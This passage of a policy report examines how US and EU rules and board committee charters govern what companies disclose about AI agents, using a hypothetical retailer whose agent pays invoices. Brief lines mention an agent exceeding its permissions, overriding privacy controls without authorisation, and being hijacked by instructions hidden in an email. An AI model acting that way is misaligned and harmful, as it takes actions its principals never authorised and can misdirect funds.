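General wording in a charter doesn't go out of date, but it makes it hard to show later that the committee missed something, because the charter never required the committee to look at agents at a particular time. This matters more now than when AI mainly wrote drafts. KPMG's *Board oversight of Agentic AI* describes systems that start transactions while managers monitor the results "instead of approving every step", which is level 3 or 4 on the scale of delegation.

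Meta's committee charter mentions generative AI only as an item in a list, but its privacy duties show that a board can be much more specific. Those duties come from a 2020 order by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Every quarter, management must report to the committee on the state of the privacy programme, compliance with the order, and any material risks identified since the last meeting. The committee must also meet the independent assessor who checks the programme, including once without management present. Only a majority of the committee can remove the assessor. If the same rules applied to Meta's AI agents, directors would hear about a serious failure within about three months, and from someone other than the executives who deployed the agent.

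### Who can change a charter, and who can enforce it

The board can rewrite a committee's charter without a shareholder vote. Committees usually review their charters every year and recommend changes to the full board.

Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) made a separate board committee responsible for product compliance, including "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation". Meta's 2025 proxy statement, as Wenger quotes it, still described that arrangement. New charters that took effect on 1 June 2025 moved product compliance to the Audit & Privacy Committee and replaced the earlier AI wording with "generative AI".

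The change may have made little practical difference, since most current agents run on generative AI. But the new wording no longer mentions "implementation", and both versions treat AI as a matter of product compliance. Neither clearly covers an agent that Meta's own engineers use to change its code. By the summer, a shareholder relying on the proxy statement would also have had the wrong committee.

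Meta's and Deckers' charters state that they are not intended to create legally binding obligations on their own. Both companies also describe the listed duties as "a guide", and Deckers adds that the committee's activities may "diverge" from them. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, which apply to the whole board, contain a similar disclaimer.

The words "by its own force" leave obligations from other sources intact. If Meta's committee skipped its quarterly privacy briefing, the FTC could still enforce the order despite the charter's disclaimer. Stock exchanges can enforce the minimum duties that their rules require of audit committees. No comparable outside rule backs FedEx's clause on AI, so if the committee never discussed the subject, the board would have to act. The board can replace the committee's members at any time, but those members also sit on the board.

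Shareholders can vote against the directors concerned or, in some circumstances, sue them for failing to oversee the company. A committee's charter and minutes could be evidence in such a lawsuit. Alphabet and Deckers require their committees to keep minutes, which might show whether a committee discussed an agent during the year and whether it asked about the agent's spending limit.

Directors depend heavily on what executives tell them. Under Deckers' charter, committee members may rely on information from management unless they actually know it is wrong. Alphabet's committee gets reports from management "as necessary or appropriate", with no indication of who decides when that is. If an agent exceeds its permissions and an executive considers the episode too minor to report, the committee may follow its charter and still not learn what happened.

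### What investors ask for

Investors want more disclosure than most companies provide. Wenger reports that in Glass Lewis's surveys, 65% of US investors thought all companies should clearly disclose how the board oversees AI, and 49% wanted that responsibility written into a committee charter or similar document. But 67% judge AI issues case by case, so a vague charter won't necessarily lose a company votes.

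Proxy advisers have also put little pressure on boards to name a committee responsible for AI. Under its 2025 US voting guidelines, Glass Lewis generally didn't base its recommendations on a company's AI oversight unless there had been a material incident. If poor oversight had harmed shareholders, it might recommend voting against the directors responsible. That policy gives boards a small reason not to name a committee, because its members would be the obvious directors to blame.

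Shareholders can also submit their own proposals, which are usually advisory. Glass Lewis counted nine in the 2025 season that dealt explicitly with companies' use of AI, the same number as in 2024. According to Wenger, several of the proposals on Meta's ballot, on subjects such as the use of data for AI and deepfakes in child exploitation, won high support among shareholders unaffiliated with the company. They had little chance of passing because Meta has two classes of shares, one with extra votes. If insiders hold 60% of the votes and oppose a proposal, it can get at most 40%.

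Some Alphabet investors have focused on the audit committee. In 2023, a proposal that questioned whether the committee could oversee AI and other risks won 8.40% of the vote, according to ICCR (2023), a coalition of mostly faith-based investors. Alphabet's founders hold about half of the votes, so if they voted against it, about 17% of the remaining votes supported it. A year later, another proposal, published in Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024), asked the board to make the audit committee explicitly responsible for Alphabet's AI activities.

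The risk committee that Alphabet created in 2025 met part of the first demand but not the second, since its charter doesn't mention AI. The votes may not have been the reason the board created it, since Alphabet had agreed earlier that year to set up such a committee in a settlement with shareholders who had sued over its antitrust compliance.

In November 2025 the SEC largely stopped advising companies on whether they could leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot. EY counted about 300 votes on such proposals at S&P 500 companies in 2026, 18% fewer than in 2025 and 43% fewer than in 2024. It doesn't report AI proposals separately, but environmental and social proposals, which probably include most of them, averaged 15% support. Governance proposals, such as giving shareholders the right to call a special meeting, averaged 33%. A request to add AI agents to a committee's charter might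 win more support if its sponsors presented it as a governance matter.

Investors seldom vote against the directors in charge. In 2026 the chairs of audit, risk and technology committees at S&P 500 companies were re-elected with 97% support on average, slightly above the 96% average for all directors.

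## How do US rules shape what companies say about AI agents?

The SEC has adopted no AI-specific disclosure rules for public companies (Pinedo, Breyer and Edrington, *Market Trends 2025/26*, 2026). Its rules don't require Salesforce, for example, to report how often its support agent is wrong, or FedEx to say when its directors last discussed AI. Companies decide what to say about agents under general rules, most of them in Regulation S-K, which covers what a company must disclose besides its financial statements. The regulation has more than 100 items, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, but only a handful could plausibly make a company write about an agent.

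### Six general items and one payment agent

Suppose a retailer has 90,000 employees, $20 billion in annual revenue and $6 billion in current assets (cash, inventory and anything else it expects to turn into cash within a year). Its AI agent pays supplier invoices of up to $10,000 without human approval. Last year the agent paid out $2 billion, sent $4 million of that to the wrong accounts, and allowed the company to cut 300 clerical jobs.

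Item 101 requires the retailer to describe what is material to understanding its business as a whole, such as its shops and products. Every company pays invoices, so the retailer could leave the agent out. The retailer must also describe its workforce, but only as far as this is material, and 300 jobs are 0.3% of the total.

Item 103 covers legal proceedings. A company can leave out routine litigation and, generally, any claim for damages of no more than 10% of its current assets. For the retailer, that limit is $600 million. If the agent wrongly withheld payment from a small supplier and the supplier sued for $3 million, the retailer wouldn't have to report the case. Some companies do report AI cases under this item. Morrison (2026), summarising a report by the research service Intelligize, mentions allegations about AI capabilities, AI products and companies' statements about AI.

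Under Item 105, the retailer must discuss the material factors that make its shares risky, but the rule doesn't specify which risks or how many. A risk factor is about what could happen, so past losses alone don't determine whether the retailer must include one. If a fault made the agent pay every invoice twice for a week, the retailer would lose about $38 million before any refunds. That is 0.2% of its revenue, so it could reasonably decide that the risk is immaterial. If it included a warning, it wouldn't have to disclose the $10,000 limit or estimate how likely a failure is.

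Item 106 requires companies to describe how they manage material cybersecurity risks and how the board oversees them. It defines a threat as a potential "unauthorized occurrence" on or through the company's systems that could harm those systems or the data in them. A fraudster taking over the agent with instructions hidden in an email fits that definition. An agent misreading a supplier's name and paying the wrong firm probably doesn't, because the company had authorised it to make payments. The case Apple warned about, in which an agent exceeds its permissions without being attacked, is harder to classify. Even where the definition fits, the retailer could describe its security processes in general terms without mentioning agents.

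In management's discussion and analysis, Item 303 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires companies to explain material changes in revenue and costs, and to disclose known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect. Suppose a retailer with $20 billion in revenue saved $20 million a year by using AI agents to cut 300 jobs. The saving would be 0.1% of revenue, and the retailer could leave it out. If agents had cut its total costs by a tenth, it would have to explain why costs fell, but not what the agents may do without approval.

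Item 407 requires the retailer to describe the board's role in overseeing risk, even if the retailer considers that role immaterial, but the sentence "the audit committee oversees financial and operational risks" would probably be enough.

The retailer could therefore comply with all six items without mentioning its agent. An insurer would have much less choice about mentioning an agent that settled claims under the same limit and with the same error rate, because claims are usually an insurer's largest cost. What the rules require companies to disclose depends on how much money is at stake for investors, and an agent's authority matters only as far as it affects that amount.

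Another SEC rule requires the company to add any material information that readers need in order not to be misled by what it does write. If the retailer volunteers that "employees oversee all payments", it may have to add that they check only a sample at the end of the month, so a cautious lawyer might prefer to delete the statement.

### Agents in the accounting process

The rules on internal control may apply to the retailer's agent even where the six items don't. They require the company to have procedures that work and to report on them.

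Disclosure controls are the procedures that bring information to the people who decide what a company must report. The chief executive and chief financial officer must evaluate these controls every quarter and publish their conclusion. If a clerk notices that the agent has paid a $60,000 invoice despite its limit, someone must tell the lawyers and executives who prepare the next filing, so that they can judge whether it matters. Presto, the drive-thru company, had no established process for this. Pinedo and colleagues advise companies to keep their statements about AI consistent across filings, earnings calls, websites and marketing. This advice is especially relevant to agents because companies publish many of their most precise figures about agents outside the 10-K.

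Internal control over financial reporting has the narrower purpose of giving reasonable assurance that the financial statements are reliable. The SEC's definition includes procedures to ensure that the company spends money only as its management and directors have authorised, and to prevent or promptly detect unauthorised use of assets that could materially affect the accounts. An agent that pays invoices or records them in the ledger is part of this system, but one that drafts advertisements isn't.

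Under the Securities Exchange Act, management's authorisation can be "general or specific". An employee who approves one payment gives specific authorisation, as at level 2 on the scale of delegation. A rule that lets the agent pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 looks like general authorisation, as at level 3. Suppose a fraudster takes over an approved supplier's account and the agent pays a fake invoice for $8,500. The company could argue that the payment was within the agent's authority. An auditor could reply that management never authorised payments for goods nobody had delivered.

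Each year management must state in the 10-K whether these controls are effective. It can't call them effective if it has found a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that the controls would fail to prevent or catch a material misstatement in time. This depends on how large a misstatement the controls could miss, not on the size of the actual loss. The retailer's $4 million in wrong payments is tiny, but if the agent recorded them as ordinary purchases and nobody noticed for months, the same fault could have hidden a far larger sum. The company must also disclose any change in the latest quarter that has materially affected its controls or is reasonably likely to. Using an agent to replace 300 people who checked invoices might well qualify.

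The rule on internal controls comes closer than any other US disclosure rule to testing the agent itself. But investors learn little from it unless the agent fails the test, because a company with effective controls usually says so in a few standard sentences without listing the controls.

At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. The smallest companies are exempt, and in May 2026 the SEC proposed to extend exemptions to about 81% of public companies, according to RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Transformative Reforms to Help Public Companies Conduct Registered Offerings* (2026). Auditors would still check the accounts of the newly exempt companies but would no longer have to say whether the controls over a payment agent are effective.

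### What SEC staff ask about AI

SEC staff review companies' filings and send written comments, which the agency later publishes along with the replies. Mogilevich, Ho and colleagues at the law firm Orrick, in *SEC Comment Letter Trend*, found at least 92 comments about AI in letters to 56 companies between 2021 and October 2024. About 61% asked companies to explain how they used AI or what the risks were. Some 30% challenged claims that seemed unsupported, and 17% asked what the company meant by AI or a related term. (A comment could count in several categories.)

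In some comments, staff asked about delegation before companies were using the word "agent". They asked one company what liability it would bear if its AI misjudged a borrower's creditworthiness. They asked another whether its AI might cause privacy controls to be "avoided or overwritten without proper authorization or oversight". Apple's 2026 warning covers much the same danger.

SEC staff can only ask about what they see, so they would have no reason to write to the imaginary retailer, whose filings don't mention its agent. A company that praises its agents to analysts but leaves them out of its 10-K is more likely to be questioned. According to Mogilevich and colleagues, the SEC has told companies to consider whether their discussion of AI in earnings calls, investor presentations and board meetings suggests that AI is material. Booking Holdings might face such a question because it praised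 AI's savings on an earnings call.

Donohue, a partner at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, reports that SEC staff continued to question companies about their AI disclosures in 2025. The staff's letters also give companies a mild incentive to be specific. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* said that a company is less likely to receive a letter if it tailors its disclosure to its own business and systems.

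### The dispute over an AI disclosure rule

On 4 December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to represent investors' concerns to the agency, asked the SEC to go further. It recommended that companies should:

1. define what they mean by "artificial intelligence";
2. disclose how the board oversees the deployment of AI, if it does;
3. report separately on how they deploy AI in their internal operations and in products for consumers, including the material effects.

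Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the committee proposed adding guidance to existing items (101, 103, 106 and 303) rather than creating a new set of AI rules, with a transition period of up to a year. The committee called current disclosures "uneven and inconsistent", citing a source that found AI-related disclosures at only 40% of S&P 500 companies. The Conference Board's count was much higher, with 83% disclosing AI as a risk in 2025. But more vague warnings wouldn't resolve the committee's main complaint, which was that investors couldn't compare companies.

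It is unclear whether the third recommendation would require the retailer to disclose that it uses AI to pay invoices. Ervine's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025) quotes a draft in which the words "if material" apply only to the effects of AI, so the retailer would have to disclose this use even though the savings and losses are small. In Crowell & Moring's account, the condition also applies to the deployment, so the retailer would not have to disclose it. Neither version would require the retailer to reveal the $10,000 limit or the $4 million in errors.

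The committee's second recommendation would have a clearer effect because it would require companies to say whether their boards oversee AI. Most US companies disclose no such oversight, and readers can't tell whether they have none or just don't mention it.

The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' and officers' liability, supports the recommendations but faults them for not expressly requiring companies to disclose the risks of deploying AI. It says companies should also report material effects of AI deployed by others, such as suppliers and competitors. A supplier's agent could disrupt a retailer's deliveries as badly as the retailer's own agent could.

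Two members of the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted against its AI disclosure recommendations and two abstained, according to Shibolet's *SEC IAC Approves AI Disclosure Recommendations; Implications for Issuers and Boards*. The opponents objected to the extra procedural burden and thought the SEC was moving to reduce such requirements. Committee member John Gulliver worried about adding requirements while the agency was trying to streamline them.

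At the same meeting, SEC chair Paul Atkins said investors could rely on existing rules to learn how AI affects companies, and that the agency should "resist the temptation to adopt prescriptive disclosure requirements for every 'new thing'". According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025), his position is that companies must already report AI if it is material. Commissioner Hester Peirce said that asking about board oversight could push companies to set up "a superfluous AI oversight function". Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw called the disclosure recommendation "very helpful", but by the end of the month the SEC had no Democratic members.

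Atkins and the committee agree that companies must disclose material information, but disagree about whether a general duty is enough to make them do so. The retailer's case partly supports Atkins, since its shareholders would gain little from a paragraph on invoices. But under a general duty, readers of a company's filings can't tell whether it
 examined its agents and found them immaterial or never examined them. Asking companies directly would reveal the difference, at least if they answer honestly and in some detail.

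Peirce's worry is also reasonable, because a board embarrassed to write "none" might name a committee that then does nothing. But even a nominal committee has members shareholders can identify and minutes a court can read.

### What the cybersecurity rule produced

The SEC tried guidance on cybersecurity disclosure before it adopted a binding rule. In 2011 it issued guidance on how existing rules applied, which it expanded in 2018. In July 2023 it voted 3–2 for a binding rule because the existing requirements were "not yielding consistent and informative disclosure" of cyber incidents, as quoted in a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. The advisory committee has made nearly the same complaint about AI.

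The guidance produced more text, but researchers disagree about how useful that text is. *How informative are cybersecurity risk disclosures?* (Adams and Moore, 2025) reviews the evidence. Some studies found that companies' cyber warnings became a weaker predictor of later incidents after 2011, which suggests that companies were adding warnings regardless of their actual risk. Another found that the disclosures still reflected how aware a company was of the danger.

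The 2023 rule created Item 106, which companies answer in a new section of the 10-K called Item 1C. In *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (2026), Haapamäki and Sihvonen examined 3,440 of these sections from the first year to see whether companies had written anything new or just moved old warnings there. They trained a classifier to sort sentences about cybersecurity by topic, and compared the risk factors with the new section.

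| Topic | Share of cyber sentences in the risk factors, 2024 | Share in the new section, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Material risks | 76.1% | 13.3% |
| Processes for managing risk | 16.2% | 42.6% |
| Board oversight | 1.0% | 20.4% |
| Management's role | 0.9% | 12.9% |
| Oversight of outside suppliers | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Other | 0.6% | 5.7% |

The new section covered different topics. The median company kept its old warnings (26 sentences, compared with 25 the year before) and wrote 29 new sentences. The topics in the risk factors had hardly changed since 2022. Companies had apparently said little about board oversight of cybersecurity because nobody had required them to.

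The new text was not very specific, though. Every 100 words contained about five concrete details, such as names, dates and amounts. Earlier research found a similar rate in ordinary risk factors. When a language model summarised each new section, the summaries were on average 59% shorter than the originals. Earlier research using the same method found that management's discussion shrinks by 79%, so the new sections contained less padding.

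The low average specificity score doesn't prove that the sections lack commitments, because the measure is based on details such as names, dates and numbers. An auditor could test the statement "An employee must approve every payment before the agent sends it," but it would score close to zero because it contains none of these details. A sentence that lists three software brands would score well without committing the company to anything.

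Larger companies and those with a risk committee wrote longer or more specific cybersecurity sections than others, but companies that had suffered cyberattacks didn't. Companies' sections also tended to resemble those of their closest competitors, which suggests some copying. Lawyers at Mayer Brown made copying easier in *Reporting Cybersecurity Under New Rules*, where they used generative AI trained on a large sample of annual reports to produce a template for the disclosures.

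Other reviews also found uneven detail. Gibson Dunn's *Cybersecurity Disclosure Survey of Form 10-K Cybersecurity Disclosures by S&P 100 Cos* (2024) reports significant variation even among the largest companies. In PwC's *Unpacking the first wave of Form 10-K cyber disclosures*, 33% of filers stated how often the board receives updates, and 8% mentioned training for directors. In EY's Fortune 100 sample, companies were far more likely to say how often the board hears about cybersecurity than about AI, for which no rule requests this information. Boards' longer experience with cybersecurity probably explains some of the gap, but it is large enough to suggest that the cybersecurity rule had an effect.

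Investors showed little interest in the new sections. Haapamäki and Sihvonen found no significant link in 1,204 filings between the section's length, redundancy or specificity and movements in share price or trading volume around the filing date. Analysts didn't ask noticeably more about cybersecurity on earnings calls either. The price test covers only the first year, and a 10-K contains so much other news that a small reaction to one section would be hard to detect. Still, the results count against the SEC's argument that the rule would help investors price shares more accurately.

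A disclosure can help hold a company accountable even if it doesn't move the share price. The experts Haapamäki and Sihvonen consulted thought the rule was valuable mainly because it makes companies document their own procedures. For example, if a company says its audit committee receives a report every quarter, that statement can be compared with the committee's minutes after something goes wrong.

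The evidence suggests that companies disclose what a rule requires, in fairly general terms, and volunteer little else. If the SEC asked only whether the board oversees AI, it would probably get thousands of similar paragraphs naming the audit committee. A question about which actions agents may take without approval would be harder to answer with a template. The committee's preference for guidance over a new rule also looks like a weakness, because the SEC found guidance insufficient for cybersecurity.

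A rule on agents would need to limit what companies must disclose. Haapamäki and Sihvonen point out that it can be sensible for companies to be vague about security, since attackers can read filings too. If the retailer published its $10,000 limit, fraudsters would know to send invoices for $9,900. It could more safely disclose that a limit exists, who can raise it, and what share of its payments the agent makes alone.

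### The 2026 review of Regulation S-K

The SEC is looking for disclosure requirements to remove rather than adding new ones. On 13 January 2026, Chairman Atkins announced a review of all of Regulation S-K and invited comments until 13 April. According to Jones Day's *SEC Chairman Atkins Signals Regulation S-K Overhaul* (2026), the SEC asked for examples of requirements that were immaterial, outdated, duplicative or too burdensome.

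The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation proposed letting companies omit any immaterial information, even if a specific item requires it. This would change little in most disclosures about agents, because Items 101, 103, 105 and 303 already depend largely on materiality. It could affect disclosures about board oversight, because companies must now describe the board's role in overseeing risk under Item 407 and cybersecurity under Item 106, even if the description is immaterial. If companies could omit these descriptions, investors might lose the disclosures that most clearly show who was responsible.

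Financial trade groups went further in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), asking the SEC to rescind Item 106 altogether. That would remove the section where a company is most likely to explain how it would handle an attacker who takes over its agents.

Risk factors are a separate problem, because companies write long ones mostly by choice. According to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*, Atkins and Jim Moloney, who heads the SEC division that reviews filings, have suggested that the SEC could publish a standard list of risks that every business faces or create a safe harbour, which would protect companies from liability for leaving out certain risks. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* notes that Atkins did not specify which omissions the safe harbour would cover.

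If the SEC decided that every company faces the risk that "AI systems may make errors or act in unintended ways", companies could delete the sentences about AI that they had copied from one another. Investors could then more easily find the few sentences that describe a company's own agents. Researchers who count AI warnings would see a sharp fall, even though companies were using as much AI as before.

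A broader safe harbour could also protect companies that leave out specific facts. Apple might drop its list of what agents could do, since the list applies to most companies that use them. A company whose agent had already paid thousands of fake invoices might argue that this was just an example of the general risk. The SEC could avoid that problem by making the safe harbour exclude past events and the powers a company has chosen to give its agents.

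Risk factors might not get shorter even with a safe harbour. Corporate Compliance Insights points out that companies may not want to give up the legal protection of detailed warnings. In 2020 the SEC told companies to avoid generic risk factors, but the average number per company kept rising. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026) reports that companies and investors disagree about the role of safe harbours but agree that safe harbours will determine whether companies feel able to cut their risk factors.

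By early December 2026 the SEC had published proposals on several related subjects:

| Date | What the SEC proposed | How it could affect disclosure about agents |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2026 | Lighter reporting for most public companies, and fewer auditor opinions on internal control | Less outside checking of payment agents |
| 16 September 2026 | Repeal of the shareholder proposal rule, and other changes to proxy voting | Fewer votes on board oversight of AI |
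| 13 November 2026 | Simpler disclosure of executives' pay | Little or none |

Baker McKenzie's *SEC Proposes Significant Public Offering Reforms* (2026) reports that the May proposal would extend existing disclosure concessions to most public companies. One current concession lets smaller companies leave the risk factors out of their 10-K. If the SEC extended that one too, most companies could also lawfully stop publishing annual warnings about agents, though many would probably keep them as protection against lawsuits.

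The SEC's September proposal would remove the federal rule that lets shareholders put proposals on a company's ballot, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). Alphabet's shareholders used such ballot proposals to ask for a committee to take explicit responsibility for AI.

The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) does not list any of the six items discussed above among the Regulation S-K items it would amend. The safe harbour for generic risks still appears to be only an idea. The existing disclosure requirements remain in effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), so companies will write the 10-Ks due in early 2027 under the current rules.

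## How do EU rules shape what companies say about AI agents?

Suppose the imaginary retailer were based in France and listed in Paris, with 90,000 employees, €20 billion in revenue, and an agent that pays invoices of up to €10,000 without approval. It could still leave the agent out of its annual report, because the EU's general disclosure laws contain no rule on AI agents. But unlike the SEC, the EU also regulates how companies use certain kinds of AI. Investors could learn a lot about an agent from the records those rules require companies to keep, though most of the records go only to regulators or the people affected.

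### The annual report

The Accounting Directive, which member states have written into their own laws, requires a listed company's management report to describe the "principal risks and uncertainties" it faces. Because the requirement covers only principal risks, the list should be shorter than in the average US report, which has nearly 32 risk factors. The €4 million that the retailer's agent sent to the wrong accounts was 0.02% of revenue, so the error would be far too small to be listed.

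A shorter list may be no more precise. UK law has the same test, yet only about a tenth of the UK reports that warned about AI in 2025 did so in specific terms.

Listed companies must also publish a corporate governance statement that names the governance code they follow, explains any departures from it, and describes how the board and its committees work and the main features of their internal controls over financial reporting. An agent that pays invoices is part of those controls, as it is under US rules. But EU law requires only a description of the controls, while a 10-K must also give management's conclusion on whether they work. The retailer could write that it has "approval limits for payments" whether an employee or an agent approves them.

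### Prospectuses and urgent news

The EU is much stricter about risk factors in a prospectus. The Prospectus Regulation requires them to be specific to the company or its securities and material to an investment decision. The company must judge materiality by how likely the risk is and how much harm it would do. The regulation bars risk factors that are generic or serve only as disclaimers, and a national regulator must approve the prospectus before the company publishes it.

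The EU requirement is close to the test of asking whether a warning could appear in another company's report. To pass, Apple's 2026 list of what agents might do would probably need more detail about Apple, such as which of those things its own agents can do. US rules only discourage generic warnings. Since June 2026, the EU has also limited share prospectuses to 300 A4 pages, with some exclusions. Anthropic's US registration statement is 335 pages long.

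Companies need a prospectus only when they offer securities to the public or seek a listing, and a listed company can often issue more shares without one. A retailer that went public in 2010 may therefore never have had to write about agents in a prospectus.

Between reports, the Market Abuse Regulation requires a listed company to publish as soon as possible any inside information that directly concerns it. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to move the share price significantly if published. In the US, Form 8-K is tied to a list of events, but the EU duty applies to any event that meets this test, including one that an AI agent causes. The company must also keep the announcement on its website for at least five years.

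Under the price test, companies don't have to announce most of what agents do. The retailer wouldn't have to announce its €4 million in wrong payments. It also wouldn't have to announce that it had raised the agent's limit from €10,000 to €100,000, although the higher limit could make the next failure ten times as expensive.

A company may delay an announcement to protect its legitimate interests, for example while it fixes a security hole. But it must be able to keep the information secret, and since June 2026 the information must not contradict its latest public statement on the same subject. If the retailer had said that employees approve every payment, it might have to disclose a very large unauthorised payment sooner than a competitor that had said nothing, which gives lawyers another reason to avoid precise commitments.

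### Sustainability reports after the 2026 cuts

Under the EU's "double materiality" principle, a company's sustainability report covers both the issues that affect its finances and its material impacts on people and the environment. If the retailer's agent regularly withheld money from small suppliers, the harm to them could be material even if the sums were too small to matter to shareholders.

Far fewer companies have to report on sustainability since the EU adopted a directive known as Omnibus I in early 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, the duty now applies to companies with more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees on average. Companies below these thresholds that had already begun reporting are exempt for 2025 and 2026. Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026)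 adds that small and medium-sized listed companies are fully exempt.

Because both thresholds must be met, a listed company with 900 employees and thousands of agents is outside the rules, whatever its revenue. A company with 1,100 employees could become exempt by replacing 150 of them with agents. The retailer, with 90,000 employees, would still have to report. Some US groups will also have to report if they have turnover above €450 million in the EU and a large enough subsidiary or branch there.

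Companies must follow the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS). The version in use in 2025 contained "nothing specific on AI", according to FTI Consulting, Trinity College Dublin and Mason Hayes & Curran's *Decoding AI Disclosure 2025* (2025), a study by a consultancy, a university and a law firm. But several standards could reach an agent through its effects:

- **Workers.** The sub-topics in the November 2025 draft of EFRAG's *ESRS S1* (2025) include working time and secure employment. (EFRAG is the body that drafts the standards for the European Commission.) An agent that changed shop workers' shifts at a few hours' notice could affect both.
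- **Consumers.** The standard on consumers covers material impacts "including through its products or services", as EFRAG's *Comparative table* (2025) shows. An agent that wrongly refused thousands of refunds might qualify.
- **Suppliers.** The original governance standard asks about payment practices, especially late payment of small suppliers. An agent's mistakes would show up there only if they were common enough to change the averages.

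In each case the company decides for itself whether the impact is material. It could also report the impact without mentioning that an agent caused it.

The European Commission has since shortened the standards. EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting* (2026) reports that the new version keeps double materiality but requires fewer data points. It came into force on 10 November 2026, according to Dcycle's *ESRS delegated act delayed Q4 2026* (2026). Companies must use it for financial years starting in 2027 or later, so the first mandatory reports are due in 2028. Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026) notes that companies may adopt it a year early.

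### What the AI Act requires of deployers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and AI used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III. FEDIL (2026), a Luxembourg business federation, gives employment screening and credit scoring as examples of these uses.

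Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what a company uses it for, not on how much authority it has. Software that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk, even if it only makes suggestions (level 1 on the scale of delegation). The retailer's invoice agent isn't, even if it pays every invoice with review only afterwards (level 4). An insurer's agent that settles small claims wouldn't be high-risk either, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers only pricing and risk assessment for life and health policies.

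Suppose the retailer has a second agent, which assigns shifts to shop workers according to how they have performed in the past. Annex III covers that use. The European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the article on deployers, shows what the retailer would have to do:

1. Use the agent according to the developer's instructions.
2. Assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
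3. Monitor how the agent works, and suspend it if there is reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.
4. Report any serious incident immediately, first to the developer and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.
5. Keep the agent's logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.
6. Tell the affected workers and their representatives before it starts using the agent.
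7. Tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

The second duty covers much of what Chakravorti wanted Anthropic to publish: who checks the AI, and whether they have the authority to overrule it. The retailer would have to appoint such people but wouldn't have to describe them in its annual report. The article doesn't require a person to approve each shift, so the agent could still work within limits at level 3.

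If keeping logs for six months is enough for the agent's purpose, the retailer could delete January's logs at the end of July, about eight months before it published its annual report the following March. An investor who then doubted a statement about the agent might find that the best evidence was gone.

None of this gives an injured worker or customer a right to compensation under the Act. They would have to rely on national law or, for defective products, on laws based on the EU's Product Liability Directive.

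### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Their reasons included delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Support for staff's AI literacy | Since 2 February 2025, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
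| Enforcement powers for national authorities | Since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a country can in practice begin enforcement only once it has set up its national authority. The AI literacy rule is one of the few that already apply to any company that uses agents, but it is weak because companies must take measures to help staff understand AI without having to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

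Some agents may avoid the high-risk duties for longer. If the shift agent is already in use before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. A conventional program might run for years without such a change, but companies often replace the model behind an agent. How long an agent avoids the duties will therefore depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

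The European Parliament and Council mentioned "Agentic AI" by name only in a list of codes that show which technologies an outside assessor is qualified to check before a high-risk product goes on sale. The last code covers agents and other "emerging AI technologies", and it creates no duties for companies that use agents.

The Act's fines can still change what companies tell investors. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the retailer, 3% is €600 million. The shift agent could therefore become a principal risk even if its mistakes cost the company almost nothing. But the retailer could warn investors about the fine without describing what the agent decides.

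### Banks, insurers and their technology suppliers

Financial companies must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025 and aims to keep banks, insurers and investment firms running when technology fails. DORA doesn't single out AI, but an agent that a bank rents from an outside company would normally count as a technology service.

A bank that buys an AI agent from a supplier must enter the contract in a register of all its technology suppliers. The contract must describe the service and state where the supplier will process data. If the agent supports a critical function, such as payments, the contract must also let the bank and its supervisors inspect the supplier, and the bank must have a plan for leaving the supplier. The bank's board is ultimately responsible for managing technology risk.

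DORA makes a bank fully responsible for complying with the rules, whichever supplier it uses. That responsibility is to the supervisor, and it doesn't determine whether the bank or the developer pays for a customer's loss.

Under DORA, a bank must report major technology incidents to its supervisor, usually within a day of discovering them, and tell clients whose financial interests are affected. But DORA defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of the bank's systems. That definition, like the one in the SEC's cybersecurity rule, would cover a hijacked agent but probably not an agent's own mistake.

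The AI Act relies partly on these and other financial rules. A bank that uses AI for credit scoring can meet the Act's general duty to monitor the system by following financial law on internal governance. The monitoring records will probably stay with the bank and its supervisor.

### Which records become public

The table shows who can see the main records.

| Record | Who makes it | Who can see it |
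|---|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk system | The system; the deployer keeps them | The deployer, and regulators on request |
| Notice about high-risk AI at work | The employer | Affected workers and their representatives |
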